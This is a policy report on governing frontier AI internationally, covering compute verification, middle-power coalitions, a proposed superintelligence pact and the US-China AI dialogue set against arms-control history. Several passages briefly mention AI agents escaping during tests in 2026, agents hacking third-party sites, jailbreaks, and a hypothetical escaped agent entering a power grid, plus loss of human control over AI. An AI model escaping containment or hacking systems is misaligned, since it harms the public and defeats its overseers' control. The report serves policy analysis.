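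The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without an inspection body. The Soviet Union had helped draft it but secretly expanded a weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. Anthrax that escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments were suspicious but had no right to inspect the site. Members later spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly to protect companies' confidential information.

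Wasil and colleagues also found that successful agencies offered members benefits in return for accepting inspections. The IAEA helps states with nuclear medicine and power, and the OPCW supports peaceful uses of chemistry. An AI agency could offer computing time or trained testers, which the Group of 77 already wants. It would also have to divide power between the states that build frontier models and those that don't. The IAEA reserves 13 of its 35 board seats for states with advanced nuclear technology and takes region into account when electing the rest.

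### Counting chips and checking models

AI chips, like uranium, are physical things that inspectors can count. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history, several of which treat advanced chips as the counterpart of bomb material. Training a large model is hard to hide. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and developers typically get perhaps 40% of that in practice. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days would therefore need about 32,000 chips. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw around 45 megawatts, enough for tens of thousands of homes. Satellite images, electricity records and chip sales could lead inspectors to the site.

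Inspectors who find the chips still need a way to learn what they are being used for. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips used for large training runs should occasionally record a fingerprint of the model in their memory. The developer would keep a log of the training, and inspectors could check whether the fingerprints on a sample of chips matched a run in the log. Even if a developer used only 5% of its chips for a secret run, a random sample of 59 chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those chips.

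The scheme would need new software on the chips and the consent of both powers. It would also miss chips that inspectors did not know about, such as those smuggled into China. Any limit on computing would need regular revision, because developers learn to get the same ability from fewer operations.

Model weights are much harder to control. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a portable drive, and a thief could copy it over a fast connection of 10 gigabits a second in under 15 minutes. Nobody can prove that a developer has deleted every copy of a model, whereas a chemical inspector can watch a tonne of mustard gas burn and know it is gone.

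The hardest thing to verify may be whether a model is dangerous at all. A model's abilities depend on the tools and instructions that testers give it, whereas weapons-grade uranium is the same in every laboratory. Britain's AI Security Institute spent five months building its hardest hacking test, a simulation of a company's network. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours, the first time the test was used. The institute called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* (2026). A threshold based on that test would have been out of date as soon as governments adopted it.

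Inspectors could verify a developer's conduct more easily than a model's capabilities. They could check whether Model X's developer ran the agreed tests, kept the model off the internet during them and reported what happened. These checks would not prove that the model was safe, but they would address the kind of failure that let agents escape in the summer of 2026. They would also expose less of the model's design than a full examination would. This matters because, according to research Hatz cites, rivals share complex safety technology only when they trust each other.

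### The argument that only a crisis will bring agreement

Some history supports the view that governments will accept intrusive checks on AI only after a disaster. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme led to the Additional Protocol, and the 2013 sarin attack led Syria to join the chemical weapons treaty within weeks.

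But a shock alone is not enough to bring about international control. After the bombing of Hiroshima, governments seriously discussed placing all dangerous nuclear work under international control, and the United States proposed this in the 1946 Baruch Plan. According to one of the studies in Hatz's review, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop the weapons spreading. China could object to an AI agency on the same grounds if the agency's rules froze the American lead.

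A crisis can also make governments share less. In 2026 the United States responded to a jailbreak by cutting off foreign users. Within months of the break-ins at Hugging Face, it asked developers to withhold new models from Britain's testers, though it relented later that autumn. Six American companies meanwhile signed a White House accord on safety, but it was voluntary and had no formal means of enforcement. Burnham told the committee that Britain had received more reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. If it takes a larger crisis than this to produce an agreement, waiting for one would mean accepting serious harm.

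Preparation affects what governments can do in response to a crisis. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and five months later states adopted two treaties, one on early warning of nuclear accidents and one on emergency help. They could move so fast partly because the IAEA had published guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, though few governments had shown much interest in them at the time.

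## Proposals for coalitions that act without the two powers

An agency that inspects frontier developers would need the consent of the United States and China, and neither has offered it. Several groups of researchers have therefore proposed steps that other states could take without waiting for that consent. These include a pact to stop anyone building superintelligence, a frontier model owned by a group of allies, and plans for using American models on safer terms.

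### The pact to prevent superintelligence

Superintelligence is AI that would far exceed human ability at almost every mental task. Amadori, Alfour, Miotti and Behrens, writing for the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI, think a race to build it would leave middle powers with almost no choices. In *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, they assume that once AI systems do most of the work of AI research, the state with the best AI will also improve its AI fastest. Its lead would then grow until no other state could resist it.

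The four researchers think such a race would end in one of three ways: one power wins outright, humanity permanently loses control of AI and perhaps dies out, or the lagging power starts a war while it still can. A middle power can't afford to compete and can't stop the race alone. It can ally itself with one superpower, a strategy they call the "Vassal's Wager". For this to work, the patron would have to win the race, keep control of its AI, avoid a devastating war and then respect an ally that could no longer resist it. With invented chances of 50%, 80%, 80% and 70% for these steps, the wager would succeed about 22% of the time.

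Most of the argument depends on the leaders pulling further ahead. So far, followers have kept fairly close, and Chinese models can reportedly do most of what Anthropic's Fable 5 can. But that record is a poor guide to what would happen after AI takes over AI research completely, which it has not yet done. The four researchers also accept that the future is much harder to predict if progress levels off before then.

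Their alternative is a binding pact among middle powers, which would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20% of both world economic output and world population. The population threshold is harder to meet. The EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia together produce roughly 30% of world output but have only about 9% of the world's people. They would need India, or a group as populous as Indonesia, Brazil, Nigeria and Pakistan combined. The 20 countries that launched the Call for Control in September 2026 have about 6% of the world's people and 15% of its output, so they could not bring the pact into force on their own.

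Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. If a state outside the pact continued dangerous research, members would increase the penalties in agreed stages, from tighter export controls to sanctions and then economic isolation. They would act together so that no single country bore all the retaliation. In extreme cases, members would treat the research as a threat that justified self-defence.

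The pact is meant to eventually include both superpowers. As it grew, each superpower would know that the other could join first and help isolate the one left outside. Members would also accept a separate system for verifying that nobody was building superintelligence. One option is the system that *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes for a treaty led by the United States and China.

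### Where the pact could fail

The pact's trade measures have precedents in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which restrict trade with non-members. But Washington and Moscow backed both treaties. No group of middle powers has imposed such measures on the United States and China together.

The pact would also seriously harm its members from the start, because they would be restricting AI services that their own companies use every day. Washington could offer any of them a separate deal, as it could with the smaller coalitions that would withhold chip-making machines. The pact's drafters have conceded that their first version did not deal with this problem. They suggest heavy penalties for leaving, but rely mainly on members believing that an American victory would end their independence, which would give them little reason to accept such a deal. The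 pact therefore needs leaders in a dozen or more capitals to hold that belief firmly, and to keep holding it after elections.

Economic pressure would also be weakest when the pact most depended on it. If leaders in Washington or Beijing thought superintelligence was only a few years away, they might accept enormous economic losses to get it first. The authors say they included self-defence for this reason. But they also consider nuclear threats by middle powers too vague and too final to deter AI research reliably, and any attack could start the war they want to prevent.

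Members would also need to know when a state had exceeded the pact's limits. Until the superpowers joined, the pact would have no inspectors in their laboratories, and the most dangerous research would probably be the best hidden. Governments would have to decide whether to impose severe sanctions based on intelligence reports that other members could dispute.

### A frontier model owned by a coalition

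*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that middle powers should join the race to develop advanced AI instead of trying to stop it. Its 29 authors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The paper uses the term "bridge powers" for countries that have substantial AI talent, data and computing but are too small to keep up with the frontier alone. These countries currently choose between depending on foreign models, which the supplier can withhold, and using less AI, which would leave them weaker as they fall behind.

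The case for pooling rests on the cost of training a model, which is the same whether one country uses the model or twenty do. The cost of running it grows with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own use. The blueprint projects that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion. Ten countries could share these costs fairly easily.

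The blueprint proposes combining public computing centres, recruiting researchers from abroad, sharing specialised data and building a model that members are guaranteed access to. According to the blueprint, 87 of the 100 most cited machine-learning researchers come from, or now work in, countries other than the United States and China. This overstates how many are available, because it includes people born in Europe or India who have built their careers in California.

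Computing power is scarcer than talent. The blueprint depended on having five European "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 AI chips, by 2027. The European Commission opened the tender only in July 2026, and the first sites are not expected to operate until about mid-2028, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). American companies would still sell most of the chips, according to a note in the blueprint.

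Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey (2026), in *Access is Not Safety*, point to distributed training, in which data centres in different countries work on the same model. Europe would then not need to find one site with enough electricity. But distributed training does not create more chips, and Europe has only about a tenth of American computing capacity. Nobody has yet demonstrated the newer distributed training techniques at the scale of the largest frontier models.

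Hatz, another contributor to the blueprint, also argues for the project on safety grounds. A customer can test a finished model, but only the developer decides which behaviour to reward during training. A partnership of states would make that choice itself and might face less commercial pressure to hurry. She and Andersson Lipcsey accept that the project would not automatically be safer, since governments anxious to catch up could also cut corners on safety, and the world would have one more frontier developer.

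### The $500 billion estimate

In *The Moonshot*, Anton Leicht (2026), the Carnegie fellow who favours trading data centres for access, estimates that a serious attempt would cost about $500 billion over four years. He wrote the essay just after the June order that cut off Fable 5, and describes the figures as informed guesses.

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced Nvidia chips, with data centres | $275–300 billion |
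| Subsidies and payments to keep voters and regions on side | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Rented computing and existing supercomputers | $25 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Foreign coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

The items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion. Some are very rough estimates, such as the $10 billion Leicht budgets for 150 senior researchers, who would cost less than $5 billion at the salaries he gives. Chips make up most of the total, so such errors matter little unless he has misjudged how many chips the project needs. Five gigafactories with 100,000 chips each would supply only a sixth of the chips in his estimate.

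Leicht's total is much higher than the blueprint's because his covers a whole laboratory, while the blueprint's figures cover one training run and one cluster. A developer also pays for failed experiments, for the AI agents that write its code and for several generations of models. Leicht thinks the small sums often quoted for Chinese models are misleading for the same reason.

Leicht would start with the EU, Canada and Australia. He doubts that the coalition could rely on Britain, Japan or South Korea to join, because they depend on American security guarantees and Washington could offer them better terms. The laboratory would operate like a private company, and a senior official from each government would serve as its link to politics. Members would commit most of their money in advance and lose their shares if they left. If Washington blocked the laboratory's chip supply, the coalition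 would threaten to stop supplying the American chip industry.

The EU, Canada and Australia could afford $500 billion over four years, which would take about 0.5% of their combined output each year. Five American technology companies are expected to invest more than $500 billion in 2026, though they also serve billions of customers. But Leicht told Reed that probably no treasury would agree to pay its share of a project with no clear business case. Leicht expects the price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, which would put it near $600 billion by December 2026.

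Leicht and the blueprint disagree most about whether a model that falls just short of the frontier would be worth having. The blueprint argues that it would still strengthen members' economies and negotiating position. Leicht thinks it would not solve the problem, because allies can buy the best American models as long as Washington sells them, and would need more than a second-best substitute if it stopped. He probably overstates this. A hospital or a defence ministry may prefer a weaker model that nobody abroad can switch off, and Leicht concedes that such models are useful where frontier performance matters less.

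The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* proposes that the EU and its partners also bet on different methods, such as AI for robots, which could reduce the cost. Leicht thinks this is worth including but too uncertain to rely on, because a rich American lab would probably find a better method first.

### What CERN and Airbus show

Supporters of a joint AI model often cite CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European governments founded in 1954. Its members have contributed according to national income for seven decades, through many changes of government. CERN shows that states can share expensive equipment and attract the best researchers. But it publishes its results, does no military work and has no rival trying to stop it. It also took almost 14 years to get from approving its largest particle collider in 1994 to running the first beam in 2008, while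 a frontier model can be out of date within months.

Airbus is closer to what Leicht has in mind, because European governments paid to challenge an American industry. French and German manufacturers set up the consortium in 1970, and it did not deliver more aircraft than Boeing until 2003. Its first airliner flew with American engines, so such a project can succeed even if it depends on foreign parts. However, Airbus had decades to catch up, and Washington let it buy the engines.

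Brookings contrasts Airbus with Gaia-X, a European project to build a shared system for data and cloud services. Airbus had a company responsible for delivering a product, and airlines that placed binding orders. Gaia-X had an association that wrote standards, little capital and no single organisation responsible for a product. After years of work, it had not produced a European competitor to the American cloud companies. The comparison supports creating a company with committed customers, but it is not evidence that such a company would reach the AI frontier.

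### Forethought's plan to bind the leading power's AI

Forethought, a group that studies how the world might manage the arrival of very advanced AI, has published a plan that assumes American companies will probably build superintelligence. The plan advises middle powers to keep as much economic and military leverage as they can while AI improves, and to use it to obtain a lasting guarantee of their independence. It advises them against attempting their own frontier model.

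Access to American models might be enough to keep other countries prosperous. If AI saves a German factory €100 million a year and several developers compete for its business, the factory might pay €20 million for the AI and keep €80 million. With only one supplier, the price could rise to €90 million. Forethought hopes that competition will continue, and that most factories, skilled workers and trusted brands will remain outside the United States.

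To secure access, middle powers would host data centres, invest in AI companies and support American foreign policy. They would also develop relations with China, so that they could threaten to send their chips and chip-making machines there if Washington cut them off. Forethought suggests that allies might one day demand a way to disable American data centres if access ended. It admits that threatening to supply China is far outside normal politics. Japan or Poland would be risking the support of their main protector for that of a state they distrust.

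For the later guarantee, allies would demand that the United States design superintelligence to refuse any order to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. Forethought hopes Americans would see this as a small concession, since they could still become far richer than everyone else.

The promise would be binding only if the United States could not retrain, replace or switch off the system, which would mean permanently giving up political and military power to an AI. Forethought, in its own pessimistic case, calls this an "insane degree" of handover. Allies also could not check the promise by examining one training run, because they would need to know that no combination of people and other AI systems could ever overcome the system that protected them.

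As more realistic early steps, allies could ask the US government to publish the instructions that govern how its AI systems behave, and to design military AI to obey international law. Forethought wants them to start now, because their leverage will shrink as the American lead grows.

### Rapid adoption

Proponents of rapid adoption accept dependence more fully. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* makes a related argument for buying American systems.

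In his interview with Reed, Leicht argued that adopting AI requires workers to be able to move quickly into the tasks it does badly. He suggested that a government that prevents layoffs might hold unemployment at 5% for a year or two, but that it would then reach 15% when uncompetitive firms collapse. These figures are illustrative, and allowing layoffs could be very unpopular.

The weak point is that a country that uses American AI everywhere suffers most if it loses access. Forethought replies that AI companies would lose a lot of revenue by abandoning large customers. That makes a company less likely to cut off access for commercial reasons, but the June order came from the US government, and Anthropic had to obey it regardless of lost sales.

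The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest in trading independence for access. It became the first foreign partner in Stargate, a huge American data-centre project, and Chatham House describes the country as "a valued partner, not a vassal state". But Washington's chip rule of November 2026 introduced new licence requirements for the UAE, which shows that the United States can change the terms of access even for a strong partner.

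### Brookings's selective pooling

Brookings recommends that countries pool only what needs scale, such as large training runs, computing, testing and some data. Each country would keep control of its own applications and could still buy American or Chinese models. Liu similarly prefers small coalitions whose members have complementary strengths over full independence.

The shared effort would concentrate on AI for factories, power grids, hospitals and railways, where American companies are less dominant. China is very strong in these areas and accounted for 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, so the coalition could not win on price. It would sell to buyers who care more about which country's law governs the supplier than about price. A Dutch port, for example, might pay extra for a control system that neither the American nor the Chinese government could order switched off.

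Governments would pay for much of this as customers. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services, so committing 1% of that would provide €20 billion a year, compared with the €10 billion in total public funding planned for the gigafactories. Japanese and South Korean companies could bid for European contracts, and European companies could bid for contracts in Japan and South Korea. Trade rules limit preferences for suppliers from particular countries, but they contain exceptions for security.

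Japan has a possible starting point in Noetra, a project backed by 44 companies and organisations that is developing models for robots and industry. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so the coalition would still depend on Nvidia. Its main robotics model is not due until around 2030.

Brookings estimates that the whole programme would need several hundred billion dollars, while existing European and national funds could plausibly provide only tens of billions. The United States might also object. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed the American declaration on AI opportunity in June. Officials wrote in the draft that a country could not both sign the Pax Silica declaration and belong to "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with American expectations. That wording could cover a European and Japanese project as easily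 as a Chinese one. It is unclear whether officials sent the letter.

Canada has already chosen a similar approach. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*, the country has given up on a single comprehensive AI law in favour of its own computing capacity, narrower laws and a different coalition for each issue.

### Leicht's case against outside pressure

Leicht also thinks most attempts to influence American AI from abroad are a mistake. He argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that no US government will let other countries dictate what it does on AI, because the technology matters too much strategically and defying foreigners wins votes at home. He doesn't expect a Democratic administration to be much more welcoming.

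His argument rests on more than President Trump. He writes that foreign rules work best when few politicians are paying attention, because officials can then agree on technical details quietly and companies build their systems around them before anyone objects. The EU's data-protection law succeeded partly this way. AI is now a major political issue, so companies can ask Washington for help as soon as a rule becomes burdensome.

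Leicht adds that failed attempts do harm. In the United States, opponents can dismiss safety rules as European imports. In middle powers, advocates seem to want their country to use its limited influence on a global cause. He suggests that these advocates work on defences against AI-enabled crime, on protecting jobs and tax revenue, and on preventing conflicts that AI could aggravate. They could then gain the trust of governments that now ignore them.

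He praises the proposed pact for honestly describing what stopping superintelligence would take, but sees "great rewards for defection" and no safe way for members to back out. He thinks that if the pact became prominent, it would offend both the governments asked to make sacrifices and the Americans it targeted.

The evidence for the political half of this argument is strong. The United States rejected the Call for Control, the Paris declaration and the UN's scientific panel. The claim about credibility is harder to assess, because Leicht relies on his reading of the politics rather than on surveys or votes. Some American opposition to AI rules would exist regardless of what foreign campaigners said.

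### The declarations as a reply

The September Call for Control weakens Leicht's claim that governments see frontier safety as a distraction from their national interest. The leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore signed it. In the text that Finland's president published, they tied stronger oversight to the aim of not widening the gap in access to AI's benefits, so governments can evidently include safety and national interest in the same request.

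But signatories gave up very little by signing the Call, because it contains no threats against anyone. It did not commit them to accept American tariffs in order to enforce it, as the pact would. It also has not changed American policy.

Britain's experience is better evidence that outsiders can have some influence. It regained early access to American models for its AI Security Institute by lobbying, though it did not dictate how developers trained them. The European Commission's planned investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI will test Leicht's argument more directly, since he considers serious enforcement unrealistic.

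Supporters of the pact can also reply that even a small chance of preventing extinction justifies losing a great deal of credibility. This is reasonable if the attempt adds to other safety work. Leicht argues that it doesn't, because campaigners have limited money and staff, and a damaged reputation hurts them on every other issue. He does accept that middle powers might later be able to influence AI development if they first made themselves stronger.

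### Developers who ask for outside pressure

Some people at the AI companies that foreign governments want to influence have asked for help. Norwegian Prime Minister Støre said he and Stubb launched the Call in response to worries expressed by AI company representatives, Anews reported. A year earlier, more than 200 people, including senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, called for international "red lines" on AI, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*.

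The requests suggest that American opinion is divided and foreign pressure might strengthen one side. The NUS Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* goes further, arguing that middle powers must work closely with Silicon Valley to build safety rules. The red-lines signatories wanted an agreement by the end of 2026, but with less than a month left, governments have not reached one.

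The private appeals are harder to verify. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* describes a meeting in Ottawa in June 2026 where speakers could not be named. One speaker, who had just returned from California, reported that staff at five leading developers were very concerned about the pace and wanted middle powers to "step up to the plate". This is a second-hand account from an advocate, and it is unclear how many employees agreed or whether their employers did. Another speaker said that if Carney called for a pause, "nothing would happen".

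That same week, at the G7 summit in Évian, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind instead urged governments to form a coalition led by the United States. Carney reportedly agreed that the Americans could lead it.

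## The channel between Washington and Beijing compared with wider arrangements

The United States has rejected most of what other governments have proposed on AI, but in 2026 it began discussing AI directly with China. The two presidents met three times between May and November. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI risks and to set up a way of alerting each other to serious incidents. The two governments have put very little in writing so far, but if they could settle the main questions between themselves, other states' declarations and coalitions would matter much less.

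### From Lima to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. That November, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. They gave up little by agreeing, since neither government had shown any wish to hand that decision to software. They did not say how anyone would check that the promise was being kept.

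Eighteen months later, during Donald Trump's state visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start talks between their governments on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). According to Fudan University (2026), the visit had moved AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for dialogue. DigiChina's forum of specialists, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, was more doubtful about what the new channels would deliver.

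The talks took place in New York in September as part of a round of trade negotiations. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led them, according to a commerce ministry statement carried by the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the two leaders agreed to create the dialogue and the incident channel. The two countries' armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

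The presidents met again for an hour on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A fourth meeting should follow at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

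### What the two governments have written down

| Commitment | Where it appears | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons, 2024 | White House summary of the Lima meeting | A way to check |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Both governments' lists of outcomes | An agenda and a regular schedule |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Both governments' lists of outcomes | A definition of "incident" and a contact point |
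| Exchange of methods for testing models before release | Bessent's speech of 10 November | A published agreement |
| Human involvement in major military operations | Bessent's interview of 20 November | Any written text |

Each government wrote its own list of the September outcomes, and the lists differ. The American version, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), says the leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" and names the new forum the Super Intelligence Dialogue. The Chinese version, in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), says "AI" throughout and mentions no agreement on the name. The next session was due "by November" in the American text and "in November" in the Chinese one. These differences are small, but if a larger one arose, the governments would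 have no joint text to settle it.

The military pledge has the weakest basis. None of the written statements released after the Shenzhen talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account carried by Global Times (2026), Xi said AI should always remain under human control but did not mention military operations. Trump told reporters that safeguards "at least on a minimal basis" would be positive. When they asked what that meant, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

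The missing definitions leave a practical question open. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike. Bessent's words would allow the first reading, under which an officer could authorise a thousand drones in the morning and let software choose every target until night.

Washington and Beijing promised in September to establish an incident channel, but nobody outside the two governments knows how it would work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that the two sides had not explained which incidents would count or what each would tell the other. In Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed what they still had to decide: the events to report,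 the deadline, the information to share and the consequences of failing to report. By mid-November the two sides had agreed only "in principle to explore" such a mechanism, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. That is a weaker commitment than the September promise.

It is also unclear whether the dialogue has met since the presidents created it. Bessent and He held their AI talks before the summit, although Chinese officials count them as the first round. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the next session was due on 27 November, and on 24 November a column by Gilad Abiri in Caixin still described it as upcoming. The September texts refer only to an "exchange", so the governments could also count the Shenzhen summit itself as one. The trade talks are easier to follow. A working group on farm trade met in Beijing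 on 23 and 24 November, and China's commerce ministry announced the meeting the next day, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026).

### The channel against the six tests

The table applies the six questions from the start of this report to the channel and to three wider arrangements.

| Test | US–China channel | EU AI Act | Paris declaration | UN panel and Global Dialogue |
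|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it cover? | Both powers' governments | Any company providing models in the EU | Six governments and ten companies | All UN members, on civilian AI only |
| What must they do? | Talk, and report undefined incidents | Test the riskiest models, report incidents, protect weights | Disclose risks and admit outside experts | Nothing binding |
| How does anyone check? | No method announced | The AI Office can demand documents and test models | Outsiders can look for published results | There is no duty to check |
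| What happens to violators? | Nothing announced | Fines or removal from the market | Bad publicity | Nothing |
| How fast does it act? | Four months from first agreement to an announced channel | Two years from adoption to enforcement powers | Signed at a one-day meeting | Nearly two years from agreement to first Dialogue |
| Does it survive a change of government? | Untested; relies on two presidents | Yes, unless the EU amends it | Each signatory can ignore it | Yes, subject to a review from 2027 |

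The channel has far better coverage than the other arrangements because the United States and China have authority over nearly every frontier developer, and could in principle order a company to stop a training run immediately. But neither has promised to order its companies to do anything. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The EU's law has much stronger duties, checks and penalties, at least for models that reach its market.

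A warning channel has a narrower purpose than a regulation and should not have to meet all the same standards. Suppose an American company's AI agent escaped during a test and entered the control system of a Chinese power grid. Beijing might take this for an attack by the US government. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche points out that it is unclear how either side would reassure the other in such a case. A quick, credible message could prevent retaliation even without any agreed rules on how to build AI. The channel would probably work better with two parties than with twenty, since governments are more willing to admit an embarrassing accident in private.

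But an accident may have victims outside the United States and China. The sites that OpenAI's agents hacked in 2026 included an Australian government data portal. The September texts don't require Washington or Beijing to warn a third country.

The channel is also vulnerable because it depends on the two current leaders. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", which offers no assurance about their successors. The AI talks are part of the trade negotiations, so a dispute over tariffs could interrupt them. The current trade truce ends on 10 January 2027, and Sky News Arabia reported that both sides made fresh accusations over each other's business rules in the run-up to Miami.

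According to Minval Politika's summary of a *Foreign Affairs* article, many in Beijing expect hostility to return once Trump leaves office, if not sooner. China therefore wants concrete results that a later American president might choose to keep. A staffed alert centre with agreed procedures would be such a result, because it would be much harder to abandon than a remark on CNBC.

China has a poor record with crisis lines because it shuts them off to show anger, which makes them least useful when tensions are highest. It suspended several military channels in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

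### What Washington and Moscow managed

The United States and the Soviet Union left the longest record of two-party deals on a dangerous technology. The two governments could move quickly when the subject was narrow. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, some messages between their leaders took many hours to arrive. They signed a hotline agreement in June 1963, and the line was working by the end of August. It was a teleprinter link, although people now call it the "red telephone". In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow why US aircraft were flying towards the scene.

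In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of war. Officials therefore knew when to make contact, which the AI channel leaves open. An AI version would be harder to write because intrusions into computer networks, unlike nuclear detonations, happen every day. From 1988 both countries also ran permanently staffed centres to exchange notices about missile launches and other matters.

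Limits on the weapons themselves usually took longer. The first talks on strategic arms ran from 1969 to 1972, and negotiating the 1991 START treaty took nine years. But the parties could check the results. Satellites counted missile silos, and under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, each country stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles within about three years. Having only two parties helped, because each had the means and a strong reason to watch the other.

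The 1972 limits also left a gap, because they froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. Engineers fitted several warheads to one missile, and the American stock of strategic warheads roughly doubled during the decade. A limit on computing power would leave a similar gap if developers kept learning to build more capable systems with the same amount of computing power.

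Earlier arms agreements also failed to bind countries that stayed outside them. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere after less than two weeks of final talks in Moscow in 1963. France and China refused to join, and France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The 1987 missile treaty did not bind China either. By 2017, about 95% of China's land-based missiles would have broken its limits, according to the American commander in the Pacific. The United States left the treaty in 2019, citing mainly alleged Russian cheating but also China's missiles.

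Most of this system is gone because either government could end it. The United States withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting strategic arsenals, which expired in February 2026. At the Washington summit that September, Trump called for three-way arms talks with Russia and China, according to the White House text in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese list of outcomes does not include this proposal.

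### A draft treaty that starts with two

In November 2025 Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California published a draft treaty to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would lead it through an Executive Council, and would at first be the Council's only members. Other states would join the treaty, and the Council could later admit powerful ones or those with "specific leverage over AI development". The Netherlands, which makes chipmaking machines, and South Korea, which makes memory chips, would seem to fit that description.

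The draft sorts training runs by the number of computing operations they use.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> operations | Free |
| From 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Prohibited |

The upper limit is a tenth of the training compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and it would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained with about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Companies could keep using existing models. Owners of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored buildings. Running at 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the upper limit but only 18 days to reach the lower one.

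The treaty would also ban research that makes AI training much more efficient. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. The drafters think this is feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Members that found a secret or foreign project could respond with sanctions and eventually act to disrupt it.

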